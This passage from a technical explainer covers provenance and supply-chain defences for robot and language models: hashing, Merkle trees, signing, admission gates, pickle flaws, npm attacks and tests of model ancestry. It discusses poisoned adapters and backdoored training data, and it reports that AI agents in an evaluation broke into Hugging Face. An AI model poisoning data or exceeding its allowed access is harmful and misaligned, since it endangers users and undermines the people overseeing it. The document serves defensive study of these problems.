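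The program then rewrites the data files in place, unless the user sends the result to a new repository. Before writing, it checks the form of the annotations, such as whether each event falls on a real frame, but not whether the sentences are true. LeRobot's format for the new text has fields for role, content, style, time, camera and tool calls, but none for the model or person that wrote it.

A team therefore has to keep its own log of the labelling model's exact revision, the prompts, the sampling settings and the software version. When the program runs on Hugging Face's servers, it installs the newest development version of LeRobot by default, so the same command could run different code a month later.

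### Proving that an episode has not changed

The log depends on cryptographic hashes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file into 32 bytes, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of the text "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that two files are identical.

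The choice of what to hash matters because a file's hash depends on how the data is stored as well as on the data itself. Version 2 of LeRobot's format kept each episode in its own files, but version 3.0 packs many episodes into shared ones. Converting a dataset therefore invalidates every old file hash, even if no joint reading changes. Hashes of the new files can show that a shared file has changed, but not which episode in it changed.

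In version 3.0, one metadata table specifies where each episode starts and ends in the shared files, and another matches task numbers to sentences. Editing a sentence in the second table relabels every episode with that task number but leaves the joint data and video files unchanged. It is safer to hash each episode's own content in a fixed order: its joint states, actions, video frames, full instruction text and provenance record.

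A hash tree, or Merkle tree, combines the episode hashes into one. Take four episodes with hashes h1 to h4, and write H(x, y) for the hash of x and y joined together:

a = H(h1, h2)

b = H(h3, h4)

root = H(a, b)

The dataset's publisher signs only the root. Suppose that someone has a copy of episode 3 and wants to check that it belongs to the signed set. The publisher sends h4 and a. The checker hashes the episode to get h3, combines it with h4 to get b, combines a with b to get the root, and compares the result with the signed one. If a single joint reading in episode 3 had changed, the two roots would differ. (Real designs also put different marker bytes in front of episodes and pairs, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.)

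Bühler and Schutera's largest training set had 323 episodes. Combining their hashes in pairs gives 162 hashes, then 81, 41, 21, 11, 6, 3, 2 and 1, with any leftover hash moving up unpaired. This takes nine steps, so nine 32-byte hashes, or 288 bytes, are enough to prove that an episode belongs to the set. For SmolVLA's 22,900 episodes, the proof needs 15 hashes, or 480 bytes.

A small team may not need a hash tree. A plain list of 323 hashes is about ten kilobytes, and signing the list works just as well for someone who has all of it. The tree is more useful when someone has only a few episodes or a team wants to compare two versions of a large collection. A program can find one altered episode among 323 with at most 18 comparisons by starting at the root and following whichever branch differs.

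### What a valid signature leaves open

Hash trees work well for detecting episodes added after signing. Suppose the arm's owner had signed the root of the 320 clean episodes, and someone then slipped in three more. The new root would not match the signed one, and none of the three would have a valid proof.

If the three episodes came from a contributor who signed them before the owner built the tree, every check would pass, as with the robot car's poisoned adapter. Each hash would match, each nine-hash proof would lead to the root, and both signatures would be valid, because none of these checks depends on whether the actions suit the instruction. Even episodes as crude as Bühler and Schutera's, which repeat one still image for their whole length, would pass.

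The contributor could also lie about the date, the operator or the arm. A signature ties these claims to a key, so whoever holds the key can't easily disown them later. If the owner finds a bad episode, they can use the record to trace everything else submitted under that key and every merged dataset that includes the episode. However, a signature does not show that any episode is harmless.

Signing a dataset also doesn't prove that a particular model was trained on that data and nothing else. Proving that requires a signed statement about the training run.

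### How existing formats handle robot data

No common format covers all of this, though several cover part of it.

Croissant is a format for describing machine-learning datasets, and Hugging Face and other sites embed it in their dataset pages. According to MLCommons (2026), the industry group that maintains it, 700,000 datasets now have Croissant descriptions. The *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) describes version 1.1, which lets publishers attach provenance to a dataset, a file, a field or a single value, including the source, the processing step and the person or program responsible. This could include the name of SmolVLA's labelling model. Fields can also hold arrays of numbers, so publishers can describe joint states and actions, but Croissant has no standard terms for calibration, operators or episodes.

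Croissant has an optional field for each file's SHA-256 hash but no field for a signature. Someone still has to check the hashes. In the specification's opening example, the values in the hash field are 32 digits long, half the length of a real SHA-256 hash.

The Data Provenance Standards began at the Data & Trust Alliance, a business group, and the standards body OASIS now manages them. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft dated 7 May for review until 12 June. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the baseline fields, which include the source, creation date, licence, privacy level and intended use. These fields suit a company that buys data and wants to know its rights. However, they describe a dataset as a whole, so they would not identify a contributor who supplied three of 323 episodes unless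 those three were a separate dataset.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA, 2025) defines provenance as facts about the history of content such as an image, video, audio recording or document. A signed structure binds those facts to the file. The specification has reached version 2.3 (C2PA's *Content Credentials*, 2026), and it is the only one of these formats with built-in signatures at roughly the right scale. The Streaming Video Technology Alliance's software library *@svta/cml-c2pa* checks live video in which each segment has its own signature, and a recording program could in principle sign each episode as one segment.

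Video signatures are still a poor fit for robot arm data. They do not cover the joint states, actions and instruction, which are in separate data files. LeRobot also encodes camera frames into new video files, so the signer would usually be the recording software, not the camera. The signature would not name the operator either. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the maker of the device or software issues the signature, and that naming a person takes an additional statement.

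A ROS 2 bag records the messages that a robot's programs publish to their topics, with the time of each. A bag from the robot car would contain every velocity command on /cmd_vel, and a bag from an arm can contain both the commanded and the measured joint positions. This makes a bag the most detailed record of what the robot did. Its metadata lists topics, message types, counts and times, and users can add their own notes, but it has no standard field for a contributor or a signature.

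LeRobot's format stores joint states, actions, video, instructions, and each episode's length and position in the files. Hugging Face's description of the layout includes no field for the contributor, a hash or a signature.

| Format | Actions and joint states | Signature for each episode | Main gap for robot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant 1.1 | As general arrays of numbers | No | No standard terms for episodes, operators or calibration |
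| Data Provenance Metadata 1.0 (draft) | None among the baseline fields | No | Describes whole datasets |
| C2PA 2.3 | No | Possible for the video only | Leaves out the actions and the instruction |
| ROS 2 bag | Yes, if someone records those topics | No | No standard field for who recorded it |
| LeRobotDataset v3.0 | Yes | No | No contributor or hashes |

Combining them is the practical choice for now. A team can keep the robot data in LeRobot's format, add a table with one provenance record per episode, describe that table in Croissant, and publish the signed root of the hash tree as a small separate file. Other people's tools can read the Croissant description, but they will not check the episode proofs unless the team supplies a script to do so.

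### Cost and privacy for volunteers

Recording provenance takes little computing time or storage. The released half of SmolVLA's data is 119.3 gigabytes, and a computer that hashes 500 megabytes a second would process it in about four minutes. At two kilobytes per episode, the records for all 11,132 episodes would take up about 22 megabytes.

A more serious objection is that keeping these records takes volunteers' time. The average dataset in that subset is about 22 minutes long (0.37 hours). A ten-minute form would add almost half to that time, and some people would stop contributing or type nonsense. Volunteers would also have to manage a signing key. The recording software should therefore fill in whatever it can and create the key itself, leaving the volunteer to confirm the instruction and the camera positions.

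Privacy is a harder problem. Some community recordings come from people's homes, and the videos already show their rooms. Exact times would also reveal when somebody was home, and device IDs could link recordings that a person wanted to keep separate. Detailed formats can also lead people to collect more than they need. An example in the Croissant specification records the ID, gender and age of the person who made each label, but a defender tracing a poisoned episode needs only the ID.

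A random pseudonym that stays the same across a person's episodes lets a defender group the episodes by operator without learning a name. The public record can give only the month, while the exact time stays in a private copy whose hash is public. The hashed data should include a long random value, because otherwise anyone could guess likely times or names and test each one against the hash. Croissant also has fields for conditions of use, so a volunteer can allow research and refuse other purposes.

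Pseudonyms weaken accountability, since someone whose key gets a bad reputation can make another. For a hobby robot arm, that seems acceptable in order to keep volunteers. A company whose robots work near people has more reason to require contributors it can identify, even if it gets much less data. It could also accept pseudonymous episodes but limit how many come from new keys, which would at least make a large contribution take longer to build up.

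## Deciding whether to admit an outside model or adapter

Suppose the robot car's team has found an adapter on a public site that teaches Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write commands for a ROS 2 robot. Before the file reaches the car, it should go through an admission gate, a checkpoint that allows, quarantines or blocks an artifact. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) describes such a gate for language models. The gate checks the file format, verifies any existing signatures and records, scans the files, and logs the decision with its reasons. The paper contains a plan for testing the gate but no results yet, so it doesn't show how many bad artifacts the gate would stop or how many good ones it would hold up.

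### Pinning the version and checking the signature

On Hugging Face, a model's default branch points to whatever its publisher uploaded last. The team should therefore download one specific commit, keep a copy on its own server, and have the car load only that copy. Otherwise the car might load a different version from the one the gate checked. The team should do the same for an adapter's base model. The adapter's configuration file names its base model, and a script that automatically downloads the model by that name could fetch weights that nobody has checked.

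A published hash shows whether the download matches what the site lists, but someone who takes over the publisher's account can replace the file and the hash together. A digital signature is harder to replace because it depends on a secret that the site doesn't hold. The publisher has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. If m stands for the model's files and H for the hash function, then

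s = Sign(private key, H(m))

Verify(public key, H(m), s) = valid or invalid

Changing one byte of m changes H(m), so the old signature s no longer passes. Nobody without the private key has a practical way to make a valid new one.

This scheme requires the publisher to guard a key for years, and the user has to find out which public key really belongs to the publisher. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids both problems by tying signatures to a login:

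1. The publisher logs in with an identity provider, such as GitHub or Google.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that links a newly made public key to that login. The certificate expires within minutes.
3. The publisher's computer signs the model's hash with the matching private key and then throws the key away.
4. A public log called Rekor records the signature. The entry shows that the certificate was still valid at the time, and publishers can search the log for signatures they didn't make.

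The model-signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) applies this to models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes a library and command-line tool for models of any format and size. According to Google (2025), a successful check means that the model is "exactly the model that was created by the developers".

Using a signature to confirm that a model or adapter came from its developers depends on knowing who they are. In the example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user verifying a model must supply the signer's expected identity and the provider that vouches for it. Anyone can sign a poisoned adapter under their own name, so a check that accepts every valid signature would admit it. The team has to decide beforehand whose signatures to accept, and it should get those identities from somewhere other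 than the adapter's download page.

It is unclear how many publishers of robot models sign their work. Sigstore's signing tool is young, and the packaging of *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labeled it "alpha". Tan and colleagues don't assume that signatures will be available. Their gate quarantines any artifact that arrives without enough evidence, which for now could include many community adapters.

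### What attestations and bills of materials record

A signature on the adapter identifies the signer but not the data or the training method. For those, the gate needs attestations, most of which use the in-toto format. An in-toto statement has a subject (the artifact's name and hash) and a predicate (the claims about it). Because the subject includes the hash, nobody can reuse a good adapter's statement for a bad adapter.

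SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a predicate for builds that records which system built the file, from which source repository and with which parameters. SLSA also grades the build system, because a record is only as reliable as the system that writes it. At Build Level 2, a hosted service signs the record, but one build may still be able to interfere with another or access the signing credentials (SLSA, 2026). Level 3 requires the service to prevent both.

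A bill of materials is an inventory of components, and the machine-learning version of CycloneDX, a common format, can list models and datasets alongside software. If every robot has a bill of materials, a team that learns of a poisoned dataset can look up which robots depend on it. A talk at SciPy (2025) proposed combining these inventories with signatures and SLSA records to automate such lookups, but presented the work as groundwork.

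Tan and colleagues use in-toto for training claims and CycloneDX for release claims. The training claims cover the datasets, code, software environment, settings, hardware and training run, including hashes of the output. The release claims cover what a user needs to know to load the artifact safely, such as its format, any embedded code, scan results and the permissions it requires.

| Record | What it could contain for the car's adapter | What it leaves open |
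|---|---|---|
| Model signature | The signer's identity and the hash of the files | How the signer made the adapter |
| in-toto training statement | Hashes of the 800 training pairs and the base model, with the script and settings | Whether the pairs are any good, and whether the list is complete |
| SLSA build provenance | The service that ran the training job, the source repository and the parameters | Whether the source deserved trust |
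| CycloneDX bill of materials | The base model, dataset, libraries, licences and required permissions | Whether any component is poisoned |

The gate first compares the hash in each statement with the hash of the pinned file. Then it applies the team's policy, which might require that the training job ran on a particular service and started from the official Llama weights. SLSA stresses this second step because a valid attestation is evidence of what happened, and somebody still has to decide whether that was good enough.

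For the robot car, the most useful line identifies the training data. If the publisher has released the 800 pairs, the team can read them and train its own adapter on the ones it accepts. Training wouldn't take long with so little data, and the team would no longer have to trust the publisher's training run. SLSA describes a similar practice for ordinary software, in which independent parties rebuild a package and compare the result with the original. The comparison is harder for weights because two training runs on the same data rarely produce identical bytes.

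### Files that run code when they load

Pickle, Python's traditional format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them. Loading a pickle file runs these instructions, which can start any program that the user could run. An attacker who hides code in an adapter's pickle file therefore doesn't need a trigger or a poisoned demonstration. Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face created to avoid this danger, holds only arrays of numbers and their names, types and shapes.

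The gate should refuse pickle and accept safetensors. If an adapter is available only as a pickle file, the team can ask the publisher for another version or convert the file on a computer with no network access and no stored passwords. Online conversion services are a poor alternative. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists them among the places where attackers can insert malicious code into a model. Any conversion changes the file's hash, so the publisher's signature won't cover the new file, and the team has to log which original it came from.

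A safe file format doesn't prevent attacks through pickle elsewhere in the robot's software. LeRobot used pickle in a feature that lets a robot send its observations to a policy on another computer and receive actions back. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), versions up to 0.5.1 load pickle data from a network connection without authentication or encryption, so anyone who can reach the connection can run code on the server or the robot's computer. GCVE (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 on the current scale and 9.8 on the older one.

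The Hacker News (2026) reported that a researcher had told the developers about the flaw in December 2025. Steven Palma, LeRobot's technical lead, replied in January that the code needed an almost complete rewrite and that security in deployment had not been a strong focus for what was mainly a research tool. The developers planned a fix for version 0.6.0, which came out on 7 July 2026. Hugging Face's announcement, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), doesn't mention the flaw. GCVE's entry, last updated a week later, still lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version, which is consistent with a fix in 0.6.0 but doesn't confirm one.

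According to the same announcement, anyone who needs GR00T N1.5, an older NVIDIA robot model, should stay on LeRobot 0.5.1. That version has a known critical flaw, so a team that pins it should leave the remote-policy feature off, or at least run it only on a network that nobody else can reach.

NVIDIA's robotics software has had similar problems. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in GR00T's code, with a severity score of 9.8, that let a remote attacker take full control of the machine without logging in. A researcher reported it on 21 August 2025, one day after the Zero Day Initiative published another flaw in the same component. NVIDIA has issued updates for both flaws. heise online's *Security gaps* reports a critical flaw in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's robotics framework, that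 also came from processing untrusted data.

Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) explains that opening a malicious checkpoint in NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for building language models, could be enough to run an attacker's code. The admission gate therefore has to check both the artifact and the version of the program that will open it.

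### What file scanners find and miss

A static scanner inspects a file without running it. Tan and colleagues list several, including ModelScan, which looks for dangerous instructions in saved models, and MALHUG, which also extracts and analyses the scripts in a repository. These tools are well suited to finding a pickle file that opens a network connection, or Python code that reads passwords.

Scanners can miss code that an attacker has disguised, which is one reason to refuse risky formats even when a scan finds nothing. A team can also load a suspicious artifact in a sandbox and watch for unexpected programs, network connections or file changes. Tan and colleagues treat this step as optional because a robust sandbox takes a lot of work to build. In their design, a quarantined artifact is blocked if the sandbox test gives a bad result.

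Neither method tests what the model has learned. A code scanner would find nothing in the robot car's poisoned adapter if it were saved as a safetensors file. Other scanners look for backdoors in the weights.

Scanners also raise false alarms, which make up a larger share of all alarms when malicious files are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 files are malicious, and a scanner catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless files. It would raise about 109 alarms, and only nine would be real. Reviewers who get used to dismissing alarms may dismiss the real ones too.

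Tan and colleagues plan to test their gate on malicious files that the MALHUG researchers collected from Hugging Face, and on checkpoints with backdoors. They measure coverage as the share of steps in an attack at which at least one of the gate's rules fires. A gate that quarantined everything would score well on this measure, so the planned count of false alarms on clean artifacts is just as important. So is the planned check of whether people can tell from quarantine reports what to fix.

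### The decision for the robot car

Once the checks are done, the team needs rules for turning the findings into a decision. Tan and colleagues leave the details to each organisation's policy. For a vehicle that moves near people, these would be reasonable:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The hash doesn't match, or the signature belongs to someone unexpected | Block |
| A scan or sandbox finds code that steals data or opens unexplained connections | Block |
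| The weights come only as a pickle file | Quarantine until someone converts them safely |
| The adapter needs custom Python code | Quarantine until someone has read it |
| No signature or training record | Quarantine |
| Everything passes, but the training data is unavailable | Quarantine; simulator only |
| Everything passes, and a reviewer has read the training data and found it sound | Allow, with limited permissions |

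Suppose the adapter is the poisoned one that an honest team published after accepting 300 bad pairs from a contributor. It passes the checks on its hash, signature and training statement, as well as the scan, so a gate that did nothing more would admit it.

Under the rules above, the adapter stays in quarantine until someone reads the training data. The statement contains the dataset's hash, so the reviewer can confirm that the published file is the one the team used. A few lines in, the reviewer finds one of the bad pairs and blocks the adapter. If the publisher had kept the data private, the adapter would have stayed in the simulator. Some teams will find that rule too strict because it excludes most adapters with closed data, and it probably is too strict for a toy car in an empty room.

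An adapter that passes should still get as few permissions as possible. Tan and colleagues recommend restricting network and file access and keeping central logs. On the robot car, the language model can run with no internet access and with its weights in a read-only folder. The model doesn't need to publish to /cmd_vel itself, and the program that turns its JSON into velocity messages can reject any speed or duration above a fixed limit. These restrictions would contain an adapter that came with malicious code and make a wrong turn slower and shorter, but they wouldn't prevent the turn, because the car needs to be able to turn left.

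### Valid provenance from a hijacked pipeline

In two attacks on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, attackers got inside the system that signs provenance records. Neither involved robot models, but an adapter that an automated pipeline trains and publishes would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

In the Miasma campaign, which became public on 1 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 32 packages from Red Hat, a large software company. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 malicious versions. The attackers used Red Hat's legitimate publishing workflow, so the malicious versions carried authentic provenance signatures. These versions stole passwords and access tokens from the computers that installed them. The SANS Internet Storm Center put the packages' combined downloads at about 80,000 a week.

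Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that someone used a compromised GitHub account to push unauthorised changes, but it doesn't discuss the provenance records. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that the changes bypassed code review and that the certificate was accurate because the pipeline had built the packages.

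The gate's simpler steps would have protected a team better in this attack than its signature checks. A team that had pinned an earlier version would not have received the malicious one. The malicious code ran during installation, so turning off installation scripts, as Microsoft recommends, would have kept it from running then. Red Hat reports that its publishing process removes such scripts before packages reach its web console. A team adopting one of these packages for the first time that day would have had no earlier version pinned, which is a good reason to wait a few days before admitting any new release.

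Three weeks earlier, on 11 May, attackers had compromised 84 package files across 42 packages from TanStack, another JavaScript project. SLSA's analysis found that their attestations were also valid and correctly named the repository and workflow, so even a gate that required the expected builder would have accepted the compromised files.

The two attacks call for different remedies. TanStack's attackers got in because builds were not properly isolated from one another. According to SLSA, a true Level 3 system would have blocked that route. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, although several reports had described the packages as having Level 3 attestations. In Miasma, the attackers changed what went into the build, so isolation would not have been enough. SLSA's newer Source Track records whether a change went through review, and a gate could reject packages without such a record.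 This works only if publishers produce those records and gates require them.

SLSA also points to a warning sign outside the attestations. Both TanStack workflow runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure". An alert for packages published by failed runs could therefore have exposed the attack within minutes. A team that trains adapters automatically could set up the same alert.

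### The break-in at Hugging Face

Someone could also alter an artifact on a hub after its publisher has finished with it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. The disclosure reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted demonstration apps), and verified that its software packages and container images were clean. The statement about packages is stronger than the one about models, because Hugging Face could have found no evidence of tampering without checking every file. It was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data.

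Later findings did not change the answer for public artifacts. Dubach (2026) writes in an August summary that the agents acted between 9 and 13 July and reached five customer datasets and some source-code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had shipped, but Dubach cautions that the agents may still have been able to make changes. So there is no known case of an altered robot model or dataset, though that conclusion rests largely on Hugging Face's own investigation.

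A team that pinned its adapter and stored the hash before 9 July can check part of this itself by downloading the same commit again and comparing hashes. A publisher's signature gives similar protection to teams that first download the adapter later, provided the publisher's signing identity is separate from their Hugging Face account. Someone with a stolen access token could then upload a new adapter under the publisher's name but could not sign it as the publisher. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

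### What OWASP asks for

OWASP's 2025 guidance lists ten measures for the supply chain of language-model applications. OWASP warns about malicious LoRA adapters and says that published models come with no strong assurance of provenance, because a model card describes a model but is no guarantee of its origin. Supply chain ranks fourth in a newer edition of OWASP's list of top risks, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The table compares the 2025 measures with the gate.

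| What OWASP asks for | Does the gate provide it? |
|---|---|
| Vet suppliers and review their security and terms | Partly; it checks identities but doesn't audit anyone |
| Use verifiable sources, signatures and file hashes | Yes |
| Keep a signed inventory of components and licences | Yes, if the team keeps a bill of materials for the whole robot |
| Find, patch and replace vulnerable components | Partly; it can reject old versions on arrival but doesn't update them later |
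| Monitor shared environments where people develop or merge models | No |
| Encrypt models on devices and check their integrity there | Only if the robot repeats the gate's checks |
| Test the model thoroughly for its intended use | No |
| Look for anomalies in supplied models and data | No, apart from a person reading the data |

Checking integrity on the device matters more for a robot than for a model in a locked data centre, because people can often get physical access to a robot. Someone who can write to the car's storage could replace the adapter after it has passed the gate. Every time the car starts, it should compare the adapter's hash with the approved one, and it should not drive if they differ.

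Pinning a version conflicts with applying security patches, as the advice to stay on LeRobot 0.5.1 shows. A team can handle this by giving every approval an expiry date. When an approval expires, the team checks for new security notices and either renews it or puts a newer version through the admission checks.

OWASP also warns that a publisher can tune a model to score high on well-known benchmarks, so it recommends testing a model on the team's planned uses. For the robot car, this means collecting requests in the words that warehouse workers use, which might well include "move the robot car forward".

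## Testing whether a model descends from the one it is said to

A signature can show who named a model's parent, but not whether they named the right one, and some models have no stated parent. The language model Miqu-70B, for example, was leaked. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), the head of the AI company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal model released by an employee of a business partner. Researchers have since shown from the weights alone that it descends from Meta's Llama 2.

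Robot builders need these tests because most VLAs contain a vision-language model that someone else trained. If researchers find a backdoor in one of these vision-language models, builders will want to know whether their own robots contain it.

### The ancestors of two robot models

SmolVLA's documentation is unusually clear about what the model inherited. Shukor and colleagues kept only the first 16 layers of SmolVLM-2's language model. They then froze the vision-language part and trained only the action expert on the community's episodes. Anything planted in those 16 layers is therefore still in SmolVLA, and any poison from the community's episodes would be in the action expert.

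GR00T N1.7, a current robot model from NVIDIA with three billion parameters, has a longer family tree. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026) gives its vision-language part as Cosmos-Reason2-2B, "based on the Qwen3-VL architecture". An architecture is only a layout of layers, which anyone can fill with newly trained weights. The page for NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2* settles the matter by listing Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the base model. The documented line is

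Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct → Cosmos-Reason2-2B → GR00T N1.7

The previous version, N1.6, used a different vision-language model, Eagle, so a builder who upgrades to N1.7 also changes which one the robot's model descends from.

GR00T N1.7 has descendants of its own. NVIDIA lists it as the base of *GR00T H N1.7*, a model for research on surgical and ultrasound robots. Another descendant, a version of *GR00T N1.7* for flattening T-shirts with two arms, is downloaded without its vision-language part. A configuration file points to NVIDIA's repository, and the software fetches Cosmos-Reason2-2B from there. A team that tested only the downloaded checkpoint would miss most of the ancestry, so it also has to pin the fetched model's version and test that model.

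A model can inherit another model's weights without inheriting its bad behaviour. A backdoor that makes a language model write certain words may do nothing once a developer has removed the last layers and attached an action expert. It might also disturb the robot's movements in a way its author never planned. If a model is confirmed to descend from one with a known problem, that is a reason to test for the problem on the robot itself.

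### Comparing weights

The test is simple where a developer froze part of a model. The owner of the SO-101 arm can compare the 16 language layers in a downloaded SmolVLA checkpoint with the corresponding layers in SmolVLM-2, weight by weight. If the later developer also left those layers frozen, the weights should be identical, apart from rounding if someone changed the number format.

Further training changes a model's weights, so the owner then needs a statistical test. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether two models started from separate random weights. The method relies on the arbitrary order of the hidden units, the thousands of small calculators in each layer. Shuffling the units and moving their connections with them does not change what the layer computes. Two models that started from separate random weights should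 therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance. Fine-tuning usually leaves each unit where it was.

One version of the test shuffles the units of one model many times and counts how often a shuffled copy resembles the other model at least as closely as the original does. With T shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar) / (T + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It then measures how well the positions agree:

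r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer and dᵢ is the distance between the two positions in pair i. If every unit pairs with the one in its own position, r is 1. For unrelated models, r is close to 0. A standard formula converts r to a p-value, and the test combines the p-values from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues ran such a test on 21 models with the same architecture as the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them. Among the pairs they list that include Llama 2 itself, the related ones gave p-values too small for the computer to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁸), while the unrelated ones gave values such as 0.25 and 0.60. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's original amount. The same test linked Miqu-70B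 to Llama 2.

The false alarm rate equals the threshold the tester picks, provided that at least one of the two models was trained with a method that treats all hidden units alike, as common methods do. Related models score far below any sensible threshold, so a team can set it at one in a million and still detect almost all of them.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the simple test by rearranging the model's weights, so the researchers built a more robust test that first aligns the two models' internal signals. It lacks the simple test's mathematical guarantee, but it separated the related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones just as well. It also works between different architectures and on single layers. The researchers used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B became the layers of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

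Testing individual layers would suit robot models, whose parts often have different histories. A checkpoint said to descend from smolvla_base might contain the right vision-language layers but an action expert that someone trained from scratch. Comparing the checkpoint's action expert with smolvla_base's would show whether it inherited training on the community's 22,900 episodes. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on language models, so someone should first try it on VLAs whose history is known.

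Two other methods also examine the model's internals. HuRef compares products of weight matrices, whose directions stay stable after the initial training. *REEF* (2024) runs both models on the same inputs, works out which inputs each model represents internally as similar, and measures how well the two patterns of similarity agree.

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) prefers REEF because fine-tuning, pruning and merging can make weight comparisons unreliable. The Llemma result suggests that fine-tuning does not always do so. Merging is a better reason to use REEF, which can handle merged models according to *ImF* (2025), a paper on fingerprints for language models.

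### Comparing answers when the weights are closed

If the robot car's team rents its planner as an online service, the team can't inspect the planner's weights, but it can send prompts to the service and compare the answers with those of the claimed parent.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send random short prompts to the suspect model and its claimed parent and record how often both produce the same next token. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue with "be". They also measure how often the suspect agrees with control models, which do similar work but are not its ancestors. The suspect counts as a descendant only if it agrees with the claimed parent significantly more often than with every control.

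Suppose that the planner's provider says it started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 1,000 prompts, unrelated models agree with that Llama model at most 55% of the time, and the rented planner agrees 62% of the time. (This example compares the controls with the claimed parent instead of the suspect, but the arithmetic is the same.) If 55% were an exact limit, the planner's result would be

(0.62 − 0.55) / √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1000) ≈ 4.5

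standard errors above it. But the 55% is also a measurement on 1,000 prompts and has its own error. Using the average of the two rates, 58.5%, the comparison becomes

(0.62 − 0.55) / √(2 × 0.585 × 0.415 / 1000) ≈ 3.2

The second figure is fairer. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 1,300 tests, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it.

Descent from Llama is only one of the remaining explanations. The planner and the Llama model might have learned from much the same text, or the planner's developer might have trained it on Llama's answers. Both models could also descend from a third. The test also can't show which model is the parent, because it measures agreement, which is the same in both directions.

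The choice of controls matters at least as much as the arithmetic. Suppose the team adds one more unrelated model, trained on data like Llama's, and it agrees 60% of the time. The planner is now only 0.9 standard errors ahead, which is too little to be good evidence of descent. Sending 10,000 prompts would raise the same two-point gap to 2.9 standard errors, but it wouldn't show whether the gap came from descent or from similar training data.

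Nikolić and colleagues tested over 600 models from Hugging Face in two collections, one of general models with one to four billion parameters and one of smaller, more varied models. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 89% of the derived models in the first collection and 82% in the second. Precision, the share of positive findings that were correct, was 90% to 95%. Using more prompts uncovered more true descendants but lowered precision, because the test also picked up similarities unrelated to descent.

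With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the general models and below 10% for the varied ones. The controls for a planner that writes robot commands should include other models that do the same.

Precision, unlike a false alarm rate, depends on how many of the tested models really are descendants, and most in these collections were. A team that screened mostly unrelated services should therefore expect a larger share of its findings to be wrong, as with the file scanners. Precision rose to close to 100% when the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, as someone checking a model card usually does.

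If the model card doesn't list a parent, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to search for one. The method picks out models that are significantly more similar to the model being tested than expected, sets them aside, and repeats until no such models remain. The resulting short list should include every true relative at a chosen level of confidence.

A model's maker can get stronger evidence from outputs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on language models tending to remember later training examples better than earlier ones. If the maker shuffled the training data, a suspect model whose outputs correlate with that random order is very unlikely to be independent of the maker's model. The test gives exact p-values, but it requires the maker's training data and takes substantial resources to run, so a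 builder would usually have to ask the maker to run it.

### When the output is joint positions

These output tests require generated text, which a VLA may be unable to produce. SmolVLA, for example, lacks the last layers of its language model, so it can't continue a sentence. Testers can compare only the action chunks.

Exact agreement doesn't work as a test for actions because two joint angles will rarely match to the last decimal. SmolVLA also starts each chunk of actions from random numbers, so it can produce different actions from the same input. A tester would have to fix the random numbers or average over many runs, and then measure the distance between chunks. The comparison is harder still if the two models use different units or control different arms.

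A deeper difficulty is that the task largely determines what a model does. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that different VLAs can behave very similarly when they succeed at the same task. Two unrelated models that both put the blue brick on the black square will move the arm along much the same path, just as two language models might both finish "To be or not to" with "be".

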